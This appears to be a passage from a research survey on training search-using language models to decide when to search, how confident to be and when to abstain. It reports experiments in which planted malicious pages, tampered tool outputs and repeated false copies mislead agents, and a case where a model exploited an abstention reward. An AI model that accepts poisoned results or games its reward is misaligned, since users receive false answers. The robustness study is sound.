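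AdaSearch also does better than skipping searches at random. Its Qwen model made 34% fewer searches than Search-R1 and was 2.1 points less accurate. Skipping the search on a random third of questions would have lowered accuracy by about 5 points, because the model is about 15 points less accurate when it answers from memory.

A model that searches less also sees fewer bad pages. When Lin and colleagues placed a malicious document at the top of the first set of results, it misled Search-R1 in 91.7% of tests and AdaSearch in 76.7%. The rates differed because AdaSearch searched in only 80% of the tests, compared with 97% for Search-R1. When either model did search, the document misled it about 95% of the time.

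The models are still overconfident after training. When they chose to answer from memory, Qwen was right 45% of the time and Llama 53%. Had they learned the labels perfectly, both figures would be well above 50%, since a question is labeled "yes" only if the model succeeds in at least half of its attempts. Raising that threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 raised Qwen's figure only to 56%. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, since the test requires an exact match, while the labels count any answer that contains the reference as correct. But a model trained with the 0.9 threshold should still have come closer to 90%.

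### Why labels go stale

A label describes the model that made the attempts, so it can become wrong as training continues. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent and found that the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. With labels frozen at step 100, the model would still be trained to search on nearly half of the questions it could answer alone by step 300.

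Lin and colleagues suspect that the bonus for matching early labels did worse than AdaSearch because the labels went stale. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports a similar shift in two image generators. After preference training, they produced good images for more prompts without looking anything up, so some prompts no longer needed a search.

Labels can also overstate what a model can do. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* tested labels from a model that had already finished reinforcement learning. Early in a new run, the model being trained is weaker, so such labels mark questions as answerable unaided when it can't yet answer them.

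AdaSearch reduces the problem by taking its labels from the model at the end of the first stage. The second stage trains only the decision, so the model's ability to answer barely changes afterwards. Lin and colleagues also tried training everything together, with new labels at every step. Decision F1 fell to 51.3 for Qwen and 58.6 for Llama, and accuracy dropped by about 1 point for both. Fresh labels alone are therefore not enough, perhaps because early in training they change while the model is still learning to predict them.

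### Penalties that follow the model's ability

Tang and colleagues first tried simpler rewards. When they rewarded only the final answer, about half of all searches eventually came after the model already had enough evidence. When they used a fixed penalty, searches dropped sharply, but accuracy was lower than with no penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.

Their method, SAAS, works out at every step which searches to penalize. The current model attempts each question eight times, four times without search and four times with it, and the results place the question in one of three classes:

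| Right without search, of 4 | Right with search, of 4 | Class | Penalty on a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Any number | No search needed | 0.05 per search |
| 0 | 1 or more | Search needed | 0.05 per search beyond the fewest in any correct attempt |
| 1 | Any number | Undetermined | None |
| 0 | 0 | Undetermined | None |

If the model can name the capital of France without searching, a correct attempt that searches once gets a reward of 0.95 instead of 1. If it can't recall the museum's founding date, the first search carries no penalty, and the reward drops only for searches beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so the model can't raise its reward by searching less on questions it fails anyway.

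In the first stage of training, the model learns to search and is rewarded only for its answer. The second stage adds the penalties once performance on held-out questions stops improving. During this stage, a 3B model's average number of searches fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0 without a collapse.

The next table compares models trained on the answer alone with models trained with SAAS, again averaged over seven sets of questions. The last column covers only questions that the model could answer from memory.

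| Model | Accuracy | Searches per question | Unnecessary searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% → 45.8% | 2.26 → 1.13 | 100% → 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% → 48.7% | 2.94 → 0.97 | 100% → 45.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% → 52.8% | 2.21 → 1.25 | 100% → 47.5% |

The number of searches fell by 43% to 67%, and accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The 7B model's accuracy barely fell on single-fact questions, but it fell by about 3 to 4 points on three of the four sets of questions that require combining facts. The model may have learned to stop searching too early on those questions.

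All three models still searched on roughly half or more of the questions they could have answered alone. This may be partly because of how GRPO uses the penalty. SAAS normalizes the attempts with and without search separately, so it never compares a search directly with one of the four forced answers from memory. If all four attempts that are free to search do so exactly once and get the answer right, their equal penalties cancel out, and the update doesn't push the model towards answering alone. This should be common when the penalties begin, because the first stage has trained the model to search almost every time.

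Tests that removed parts of the method support both fresh labels and the two stages, though not strongly. For the 3B model, freezing the labels before training lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.8%, with about the same number of searches. Applying the penalties from the start lowered it to 40.9%. But requiring four correct unaided attempts instead of two for "no search needed" also lowered accuracy, to 43.0%, even though this change penalizes fewer searches and should have protected accuracy if anything. A drop of nearly 3 points with no clear cause suggests that training runs vary by about that much, in which case the 3-point loss from frozen labels could be partly chance.

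### Imitating the most economical success

AKBE, the method in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, also tries each question with and without tools at every step. It leaves the reward alone and gives the model an example to imitate, taken from the model's own attempts:

- If only attempts with tools succeed, the example is the correct attempt with the fewest calls.
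- If attempts succeed both with and without tools, or only without them, the example is a correct attempt without tools.
- If every attempt fails, there is no example.

The training objective adds this imitation to the usual GRPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - \lambda \sum_{q} \log \pi_\theta(y_q^* \mid q)$$

Here *q* is a question, not the assisted success rate, *y*\* is the chosen example, and π is the probability that the current model would write it. The weight λ sets how strongly the model imitates *y*\*, and 0.05 worked best. Above 0.2, accuracy dropped sharply as the model stopped making calls it needed.

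These are the results for two models, with calls per question in brackets:

| Training | Qwen3-4B: several facts | Qwen3-4B: single fact | Qwen2.5-7B: several facts | Qwen2.5-7B: single fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 45.4% (3.16) | 55.0% (1.41) | 43.2% (3.77) | 54.0% (1.05) |
| OTC | 41.3% (2.06) | 54.9% (1.02) | 40.7% (1.56) | 53.9% (1.00) |
| AKBE, labels from a finished model | 45.8% (2.45) | 55.1% (1.22) | 44.2% (2.68) | 54.1% (1.01) |
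| AKBE | 46.8% (2.60) | 55.9% (1.16) | 45.2% (2.94) | 54.6% (1.00) |

AKBE made fewer calls than Search-R1 and was slightly more accurate in every column. OTC made even fewer calls but lost accuracy on questions that combine facts. Fresh labels added only 0.5 to 1 point over labels from a finished model, but they did so in all four columns.

On single-fact questions, however, the 7B model averaged 1.00 calls, which suggests that it searched once for nearly every question, including those it could answer alone. AKBE seems to have taught it to stop after the first search, but not to skip that search. The reward still favours any search that raises accuracy, and imitation at a weight of 0.05 may be too weak to overcome this.

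Without the examples that include tool calls, accuracy on questions that combine facts fell from 46.9% to 43.6%, below the 45.4% from GRPO alone. A model that imitates only direct answers learns to answer directly too often, even if answering directly was the right choice in each example.

AKBE also counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly even once in eight unaided attempts, so luck can easily decide the label. The table gives the chance that each rule marks a question as answerable unaided. For AdaSearch, it assumes ten attempts, the number Lin and colleagues used to balance their training set.

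| True *p* | AdaSearch: at least 5 of 10 | SAAS: at least 2 of 4 | AKBE: at least 1 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Under 1% | 5% | 57% |
| 0.30 | 15% | 35% | 94% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 69% | Over 99% |
| 0.80 | 99% | 97% | Over 99% |

AKBE's rule counts a question as known if the model gets it right at least once in eight attempts. A question that the model gets right one time in ten will therefore count as known more often than not, and the model will then imitate its lucky guess. Some of this noise averages out over many training steps because the model makes new attempts each time, but the rule still favours direct answers on average. More attempts would make the labels more reliable if the rule also required a higher share of successes. AdaSearch is less sensitive to the number of attempts than the table suggests. With a single attempt per question, the Qwen model still reached a decision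 F1 of 52.1 and an accuracy of 35.1%, perhaps because errors in individual labels partly cancel out across thousands of questions.

### Learning to hedge in a group

Even without labels, a model can learn what it knows. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) groups several agents, all based on Google's open model Gemma2-9b. Each agent has a different search tool, so one may find an answer that another can't. An agent can answer from memory, search, or express doubt, and the reward depends on how well the group does.

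This reward encourages an agent to be honest about its limits. Suppose two helpers give different answers, one with a 90% chance of being right and the other with a 20% chance. If both sound certain, the group can only pick between them at random, and will be right 55% of the time on average. If the weaker helper hedges, the group can follow the stronger one and be right 90% of the time. The weaker helper therefore gets more reward for expressing doubt, even though nobody has labelled its answer as unreliable. The incentive would be weaker if everyone could see which helper had the right tool, because the group could then ignore the other one whatever it wrote.

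The agents' training also helped when a single agent worked alone, and it improved decisions on Natural Questions and EntityQuestions, which were not in the training data. The paper compared this with training a model directly on whether its own answers were correct, which is close to the labels in AdaSearch. The directly trained model searched too little on the unseen questions, apparently because it had learned which training questions it could answer and then treated too many new questions as ones it knew.

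### Self-knowledge or familiar questions

A model that matches its labels may have learned to judge its own knowledge, or it may have learned which kinds of question in the training set usually get a "yes". In the second case, its decisions should get worse on new sets of questions. AdaSearch allows a partial test, because its training used only Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table compares the Qwen model's decision F1 on each set with the score it would get by never searching, calculated from the accuracy of the model trained without search:

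| Questions | In training? | Accuracy from memory | Decision F1, never searching | Decision F1, AdaSearch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Yes | 21.7% | 35.7 | 49.0 | 13.3 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 20.5% | 34.0 | 57.5 | 23.5 |
| TriviaQA | No | 44.9% | 62.0 | 71.7 | 9.7 |
| PopQA | No | 17.3% | 29.5 | 58.8 | 29.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | No | 28.0% | 43.8 | 65.5 | 21.7 |
| MuSiQue | No | 5.9% | 11.1 | 25.2 | 14.1 |
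| Bamboogle | No | 23.2% | 37.7 | 50.0 | 12.3 |

The average gain is 18 points on the two familiar sets and 17 on the five new ones, so the model hasn't merely memorised which training questions it can answer. SAAS also works on new sets. On TriviaQA, the 7B model averaged 0.56 searches per question, so it answered at least 44% of the questions without searching. Its accuracy was still 74.0%, the same as when it searched more than twice per question. Skipping 44% of the searches at random would have given about 66%, based on the untrained model's accuracy from memory. Training probably improved the model's accuracy from memory, but that alone is unlikely to explain the whole 8-point gap.

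But all seven sets consist of short factual questions that Wikipedia can mostly answer, so the new questions aren't very different from the old ones. The largest gain is on PopQA, a set of templated questions about people and things of varying fame. A model could do well there by learning that its answers tend to be right for famous subjects and wrong for obscure ones, and the same rule would work for almost any other model.

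Lin and colleagues also tested questions that nobody can answer from memory. AdaSearch searched on all of them, while the model trained with a simple penalty searched on only 43%. Search-R1 reached 98.5%, but only because it searches on almost everything. AdaSearch's result is better evidence that a model can tell when it needs to search, since it skips about a third of searches on other questions, though unanswerable questions like these may be easy to recognise from their wording.

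Written reasoning seems to help on unfamiliar questions. When Lin and colleagues trained the decision by imitation, using only yes-or-no answers without reasoning, decision F1 fell by 2.9 points for Qwen and 5.0 for Llama, and the gap was larger on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. However, the reasoning often isn't about the model's own knowledge. Two other language models evaluated 500 of AdaSearch's attempts and rated only 44% to 48% as both examining the model's knowledge and clearly concluding whether it was enough.

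Kadavath and colleagues' test with two models would separate self-knowledge from general difficulty. Researchers could take the questions that only Qwen or only Llama can answer and check whether each trained model skips the search mainly on the ones it can answer. This would take little extra work, because the AdaSearch experiments already include both models and the same seven test sets. Without this test, the results are consistent with each model being good at telling hard questions from easy ones while using only a little information about its own abilities. Evidence from probes on factual questions suggests the same.

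AdaSearch and SAAS also used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for larger ones. A leading model can answer many more of these questions from memory, so most of its labels would be "answer alone". The questions it can't answer would probably be about rarer facts, which would be harder to pick out by whether a name sounds famous.

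## How sure the model is after the tool has replied

After a model searches for a museum's founding date, it must decide whether to accept the date in the results, search again, keep the date it remembered, or abstain. The best choice depends on the model's chance of being right with the results in its context, written *p*ₑ here to distinguish it from the unaided success rate *p*.

Suppose the model is 90% sure of a date, search engines give the right date 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 such questions, the model and the search disagree about 145 times. The search is right in 95 of those cases, the model's memory in 45 and neither in 5. When they disagree, the model should therefore switch to the search result, but with only 66% confidence. This is lower than its confidence before the search, which is a good reason to search again. If the model had been 99% sure,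 its memory would be right in 83% of the disagreements, and it should keep its own answer.

### Accepting a wrong result

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such conflicts by tampering with what the tools returned. Fourteen models searched the web to answer 418 factual questions, and the researchers replaced the right answer in the search results with a plausible wrong one, such as the name of a former German chancellor. The models also ran code to do 300 calculations. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the code's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. In a third test, they planted false claims in a subagent's document summaries.

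The override rate is how often a model repeats the planted answer on questions that it gets right in at least two of three attempts without the tool. Luck can't explain much of it, because the model has to give the planted answer and not just any wrong one. These are the rates for seven of the models:

| Model | Search: right without the tool | Search: override rate | Code: right without the tool | Code: override rate | Subagent: override rate |
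|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5% | 21.3% | 94.0% | 7.1% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.8% | 66.0% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 47.1% | 76.4% | 93.6% | 60.2% | 31.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.4% | 59.1% | 93.0% | 4.7% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.8% | 49.5% | 85.3% | 42.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.8% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 34.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 57.2% | 44.1% | 91.1% | 17.0% | 22.7% |
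| Average of all 14 | 54.7% | 56.4% | 85.3% | 33.5% | 26.8% |

Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) took a smaller version of the search test and had override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%.

Models repeated answers planted in search results more often for facts that change quickly, which is sensible because their memory of those facts is more likely to be out of date. But even on facts that never change, they dropped more than half of their correct answers for the planted ones. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. In arithmetic, they accepted wrong results more often for powers and logarithms than for addition, and more often when the wrong result had the correct sign.

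Some of this deference is reasonable. Real code interpreters almost never return a wrong product, so a model that gets 93% of arithmetic problems right on its own should normally trust the interpreter. But that doesn't justify repeating gross errors, which a rough estimate would expose. When the results were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, the models still repeated 24.5% of them on average, and GPT-5.4 nano repeated 54.7%.

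When the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B repeated a planted sum, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% of the time. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a planted value included a warning to the user. When six models received the altered program output in a user message instead of from their own tool call, the share they repeated fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool at all, but the models were evidently able to reject these numbers. With search results, changing the source made almost no difference.

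Simple remedies helped a little. Telling the models to check conflicting results with further tool calls cut the share of planted answers they repeated from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, while accuracy with untampered results stayed about the same. After GRPO training on a mixture of true and altered search results, with a reward for correct answers, the share fell by 2.5 points for one model and rose slightly for the other two.

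### Many copies of one mistake

Searching again helps only if it turns up new information. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model. They left the Wikipedia article with the right answer in place and added up to eight pages that stated the same wrong answer in different words. One false page changed between 29% and 48% of the answers that the models had previously got right, and eight changed between 58% and 66%.

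The copies worked mainly by keeping the models from finding the article. They filled the top search results, and the models tended to stop searching once a page stated an answer. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question without the copies and 1.89 with eight of them. Eight copies of the true answer cut its searching by the same amount, so the model was responding to repetition, whether the answer was true or false. A 7B model that Yang, Zeng and Li trained in the same way as Search-R1 switched to the false answer in 34% of cases when it had found the article and in 82% when it hadn't.

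More searching alone doesn't solve this. When the application forced Search-R1 to make at least three searches, the share of runs that found the article rose from 14% to 30%, but the model still switched its answer on 56% of questions, down from 64%. It used many of the extra searches to look for confirmation of the false answer.

### Confidence after a search and after running code

A model that stays unsure after a bad search can still search again or abstain. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that this depends on the tool. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to state its confidence in three conditions: without tools, with a tool and a suitable prompt, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. To compare like with like, they averaged its confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three:

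| Questions | Tool | Accuracy: no tool → prompted → trained | Confidence when wrong: no tool → prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% → 5.8% → 19.8% | 0.968 → 0.904 → 0.879 |
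| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Code can fail visibly, with a syntax error or a crash, which shows that something is wrong. A search almost always returns something, and the model may take relevant-looking pages as support for its answer. It may also treat the question as settled because it has looked it up.

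The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the search questions are about facts and the code questions are about mathematics. A more direct test would hide the code interpreter's error messages from the model, or have the search engine report when it finds nothing relevant, and check whether the model's confidence changes as predicted.

The figures also cover only wrong answers. Unaided, the model got 15.5% of Natural Questions right, so if its confidence was about 0.88 on all questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was around 0.72. After search training the gap was 0.528. Calibration over all questions therefore probably improved, because accuracy rose much faster than confidence. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a 7B model that could search both before and after training. Reinforcement learning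 raised its accuracy from 13.7% to 37.0% and cut its calibration error from 0.633 to 0.518. But its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), fell from 0.581 to 0.552. The code-trained model did no better, with an AUROC of 0.489 on AIME 2024, so its lower confidence was of little use for deciding which answers to check.

*TimeSeek* (2026), a study of agents that forecast events, suggests that the effect of search varies by subject. In the study, search helped with macroeconomics and sport but was often neutral or harmful for politics and science.

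Larger models can do much better. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with between 27 billion and a trillion parameters on difficult research tasks, and asked for a confidence score at every step. Confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. The models often switched to a new line of search, on average 8.5 times per attempt on the hardest set of English-language questions, and confidence in an abandoned line is a poor predictor of whether the eventual answer is correct. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which they found more effective than intervening midway.

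Calibration also depends on exactly when the model is asked for its confidence. Xu and colleagues asked right after the last search result and again after the answer. The first score was better calibrated in all four models they tested, although the second sometimes had a slightly higher AUROC. The second score depended heavily on the model's activations at the first. In attempts with wrong answers, the researchers replaced those activations with the average from attempts with right answers. This raised the second score up to five times as much as the same replacement at the end of the answer did. Some copying is unsurprising, since the model could see the first score when it gave the second.

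### Paying for accurate confidence

Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately, so Xuan and colleagues rewarded accurate confidence too. They wanted to reduce expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting answers into ten bands by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. They started with an existing reward that subtracts a Brier term, so that with a stated confidence of *s*, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *s*)² and a wrong one earns −*s*².

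Under this reward, a right answer given with zero confidence earns nothing, and so does a wrong answer given with zero confidence. The new reward separates the two cases:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1 - s)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2 s^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much the stated confidence affects the reward. A right answer now always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. If the two constants are equal, the expected reward is highest when *s* equals *p*ₑ, so reporting confidence accurately is the best policy under both rewards.

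The rewards differ in how much they increase as the model gets better at the task. For a model that reports its confidence accurately, the expected reward is *p*ₑ² with the full Brier term and *p*ₑ + β*p*ₑ² with the separated reward. Raising the chance of success on a hard question from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the Brier reward, but at least 0.10 to the separated reward. A weak model can therefore gain more under the Brier reward by reporting low confidence than by improving its answers.

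The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, followed by calibration error:

| Model | Correct answer only | With the full Brier term | Separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1%, 0.528 | 22.3%, 0.091 | 45.5%, 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1%, 0.363 | 65.2%, 0.221 | 69.3%, 0.238 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7%, 0.452 | 28.5%, 0.115 | 45.5%, 0.272 |

The full Brier term gave the lowest calibration error but roughly halved the 3B model's accuracy. The separated reward preserved accuracy and still cut calibration error by a third to two-fifths. It also raised the 3B model's AUROC from 0.600 to 0.699, which rescaling the confidence scores could not have done. Xuan and colleagues tried MASH's penalty on searches as an alternative, but it had much less effect on the 3B model.

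With the separated reward, the Brier score of the 3B and 4B models almost exactly equals their calibration error on every test. This happens when a model reports only confidences close to 0% or 100%, so these models probably learned to judge each answer right or wrong instead of estimating how likely it is to be right. On code, the reward reduced the calibration error from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024, where the model is usually wrong.

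An outside test by Xu and colleagues was less favourable to the separated reward. They trained a 7B model with each reward and averaged the results over eight sets of questions. The separated reward reduced the calibration error from 0.518 to 0.300 but also lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.5%, while the full Brier term reached an error of 0.188 with accuracy at 36.7%. Which reward does better therefore depends on the model and the set-up. Xu and colleagues' own method reached an error of 0.178 with accuracy at 37.5%. It adds the stated confidence, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, to the reward for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. Under this term, the model does best by reporting 0.9 whenever *p*ₑ is above 50% and 0.1 otherwise. That is useful for a decision with a threshold near 50%, but much less so for a drug dose, where the user may need 99%.

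### Searching for answers that don't exist

Search can make models less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. According to its summary, search improved accuracy on the answerable questions by 24.0% and reduced correct abstention on the unanswerable ones by 12.8%, both relative changes. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 13.3, from 55.5% to 68.8%, and abstention fell by 7.0, from 54.7% to 47.7%. However, the nine models' abstention scores without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%, so the fall is closer to 6 points.

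One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that fall. Its correct abstentions dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average and one of them, Kimi K2, improved slightly. The harm to abstention is therefore modest for most of these models. The kind of question matters more than whether the model can search:

| Why the question has no answer | Example | Abstained without search | Abstained with search |
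|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows yet | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| It assumes something false | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| It leaves out something essential | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Search results seldom show that a question has no answer, because people mostly write about what they know. Only 13% to 22% of the pages retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. The models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant pages contained such a sign, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. This fits the explanation Xuan and colleagues give for overconfidence after a search, though such pages may also be more likely to turn up when a question is obviously unanswerable. Adding ten artificial pages per question to the collection raised abstention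 by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search engine ranked them too low. Including examples of good abstentions in the prompt raised abstention more, from 50.2% to 63.4% across six models, but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

### Why a model stops abstaining

Training for correct answers can reduce abstention much more than access to search does. Yang, Zeng and Li trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 method, using a prompt that allowed it to abstain. They tested it on questions whose supporting passages they had deleted from its copy of Wikipedia. In three separate runs, abstention fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps.

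This method gives a reward of 0 for both abstentions and wrong answers, so the best policy is always to guess. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01.

The 47% overstates what the model lost, though. Every model's abstention rate was at most about 10 percentage points higher when the evidence was missing than when it was present. Most of the original abstentions must therefore have come from a general tendency to abstain that had little to do with the evidence.

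To make abstention worthwhile, a developer can subtract a penalty λ for each wrong answer. Answering then has an expected reward of *p*ₑ − λ(1 − *p*ₑ), and abstaining still earns 0. Answering is better when

$$p_e - \lambda(1 - p_e) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_e > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

The threshold is zero with no penalty, 9% with a penalty of 0.1, 50% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9. A developer can therefore choose the penalty, λ, according to how much harm a wrong answer would do. If abstaining earns a reward *a*, the threshold becomes (*a* + λ)/(1 + λ).

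Searching again can be better than answering now or abstaining. Suppose λ is 1 and *p*ₑ is 40%. Answering now has an expected reward of −0.20, and abstaining has a reward of 0. If another search reduces the reward by 0.05 and has a 30% chance of raising *p*ₑ to 90%, the model can search, answer if *p*ₑ rises, for an expected reward of 0.80 before subtracting the 0.05, and abstain otherwise. The expected reward of searching is then 0.30 × 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.19.

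GRPO can undo the developer's choice of λ, just as it cancels the size of a penalty on tool calls. Suppose a model abstains on two of eight attempts at a question and answers wrongly on the other six. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, whether λ is 0.01 or 10. With λ at 0.1, Yang, Zeng and Li found that ordinary GRPO raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps, although the threshold was only 9%. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation prevented this.

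*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related side effect outside search. Raising the reward for abstaining on hard questions also raises the group's average reward, which shrinks the advantage of the rare correct answers. Their method avoids this by adjusting the advantage of the abstentions afterwards, but it beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 question sets.

The full EchoSpec method combines the penalty with demonstrations of persistent searching and with training questions whose evidence is missing, on which abstaining earns a reward of 1. With this method, eight false copies overturned 29% of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers, down from 59%. The trained model abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was deleted and on 27.8% when it was intact, so it distinguished the two cases poorly. A version based on Llama 3.1 8B did better, at 52.5% and 25.0%. On seven standard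 question sets, the Qwen model was right on 47.1% of the questions it answered, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. But it answered fewer questions, so it got 34.9% of all questions right, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1.

### Matching the reward to the question

A single reward for abstaining treats easy and hard questions alike. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, instead set it separately for each question. They first measure how often a model with search, trained without any reward for abstaining, answers the question correctly. This is the assisted success rate *q*. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention

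$$1 - \max(q,\ 0.05)^{\gamma}$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, is a "courage" setting. With γ at 1, answering is better when *q* is above 50%. With γ at 0.2, the break-even point is about 25%. A second adjustment raises the reward for abstaining when the model abstains less often than these rates imply, and lowers it when the model abstains more often.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, after it had imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, and averaged the results over three sets of questions that combine several facts:

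| Reward for abstaining | Right, of all questions | Abstained | Right, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Set by question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| Set by question, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% |

With γ at 0.2, the model gave 15.7 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 2.3 fewer right ones. Abstaining at random on the same number of questions would have lost about 10 right answers, so the model was fairly good at choosing when to abstain. The advantage over a fixed reward is clear at this setting but small at higher rates of abstention.

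Without the initial imitation, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining made the model abstain on 99.9% of questions. In theory, it should have answered whenever its chance of being right was above 5%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues describe this as the model exploiting the reward. The cancellation in GRPO may explain why it happened. In a group with no right answers, an abstention rewarded with 0.05 gets the same large advantage as one rewarded with 0.5, and an untrained search agent produces many such groups.

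Yang, Zeng and Li tested the model that Zhang, Fan and colleagues released and found that it did not abstain, even when the evidence was missing. The model had trained with a limit of 20 turns, but the test allowed only four searches. In about 60% of the runs they examined, it attempted a fifth, so the test often stopped it before it had finished. With eight searches allowed, it still abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions, which suggests that what it learned about when to abstain depends heavily on its training conditions.

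## Delegating to a subagent or another model

A model that can't answer a question by searching can delegate it to another agent. As with a tool call, delegating is worthwhile when the assisted success rate *q* exceeds the unaided rate *p* by enough to justify the extra resources. But both rates are harder to estimate for a long task than for a multiplication problem.

A model can estimate its reliability on single steps well and still misjudge its chance of completing the whole task, because small errors in the estimate compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. At 98% per step, the chance is 36%. Agents can catch and repair some of their mistakes, so the gap in actual success rates is usually smaller.

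The assisted rate, *q*, depends on how well the model briefs the helper and uses its report, as well as on the helper's ability. Suppose a model would succeed at a subtask 75% of the time, and a helper with a clear brief would succeed 85% of the time. The model writes a clear brief 95% of the time and makes proper use of a correct report 95% of the time. If any failure spoils the result, *q* is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.77. If delegating needs a gain of more than 0.05 to be worthwhile, the gain of 0.02 is too small, even though the helper is better at the work. The model also has to assess the report without having seen how the helper produced it, and models often accept false reports.

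### Skill, speed and a fresh context

A model may delegate because the helper is better at the work, because several helpers can work at once, or because the work would clutter its own context. Only the first reason depends mainly on how the model's ability compares with the helper's.

A model might take three minutes to find the founding date of each of twelve rodeo halls of fame, or 36 minutes in all. Twelve copies working at once might finish in five minutes, including the time to write the briefs and combine the reports. Each copy is as likely as the original to find its date, so *p* and *q* are about equal for every subtask. The decision to delegate depends on whether the subtasks are independent, how much the user values saving half an hour, and what the extra computation costs.

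Delegating to a subagent with a fresh context also saves space in the main agent's context. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a research model whose subagents are copies of itself with empty contexts. The subagents read the web pages, which leaves more of the main agent's 128,000-token context for planning and checking. Delegating a search can therefore be right even when the main agent would do it just as well. Because the benefit comes in the main agent's later steps, the model has to predict how much the raw pages would interfere with them.

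These different purposes make it hard to say when delegation is unnecessary. A subagent that is no more accurate than the orchestrator doesn't help if the purpose is to add skill, but it may be worth using if the purpose is to save time.

### Forecasting success on a whole task

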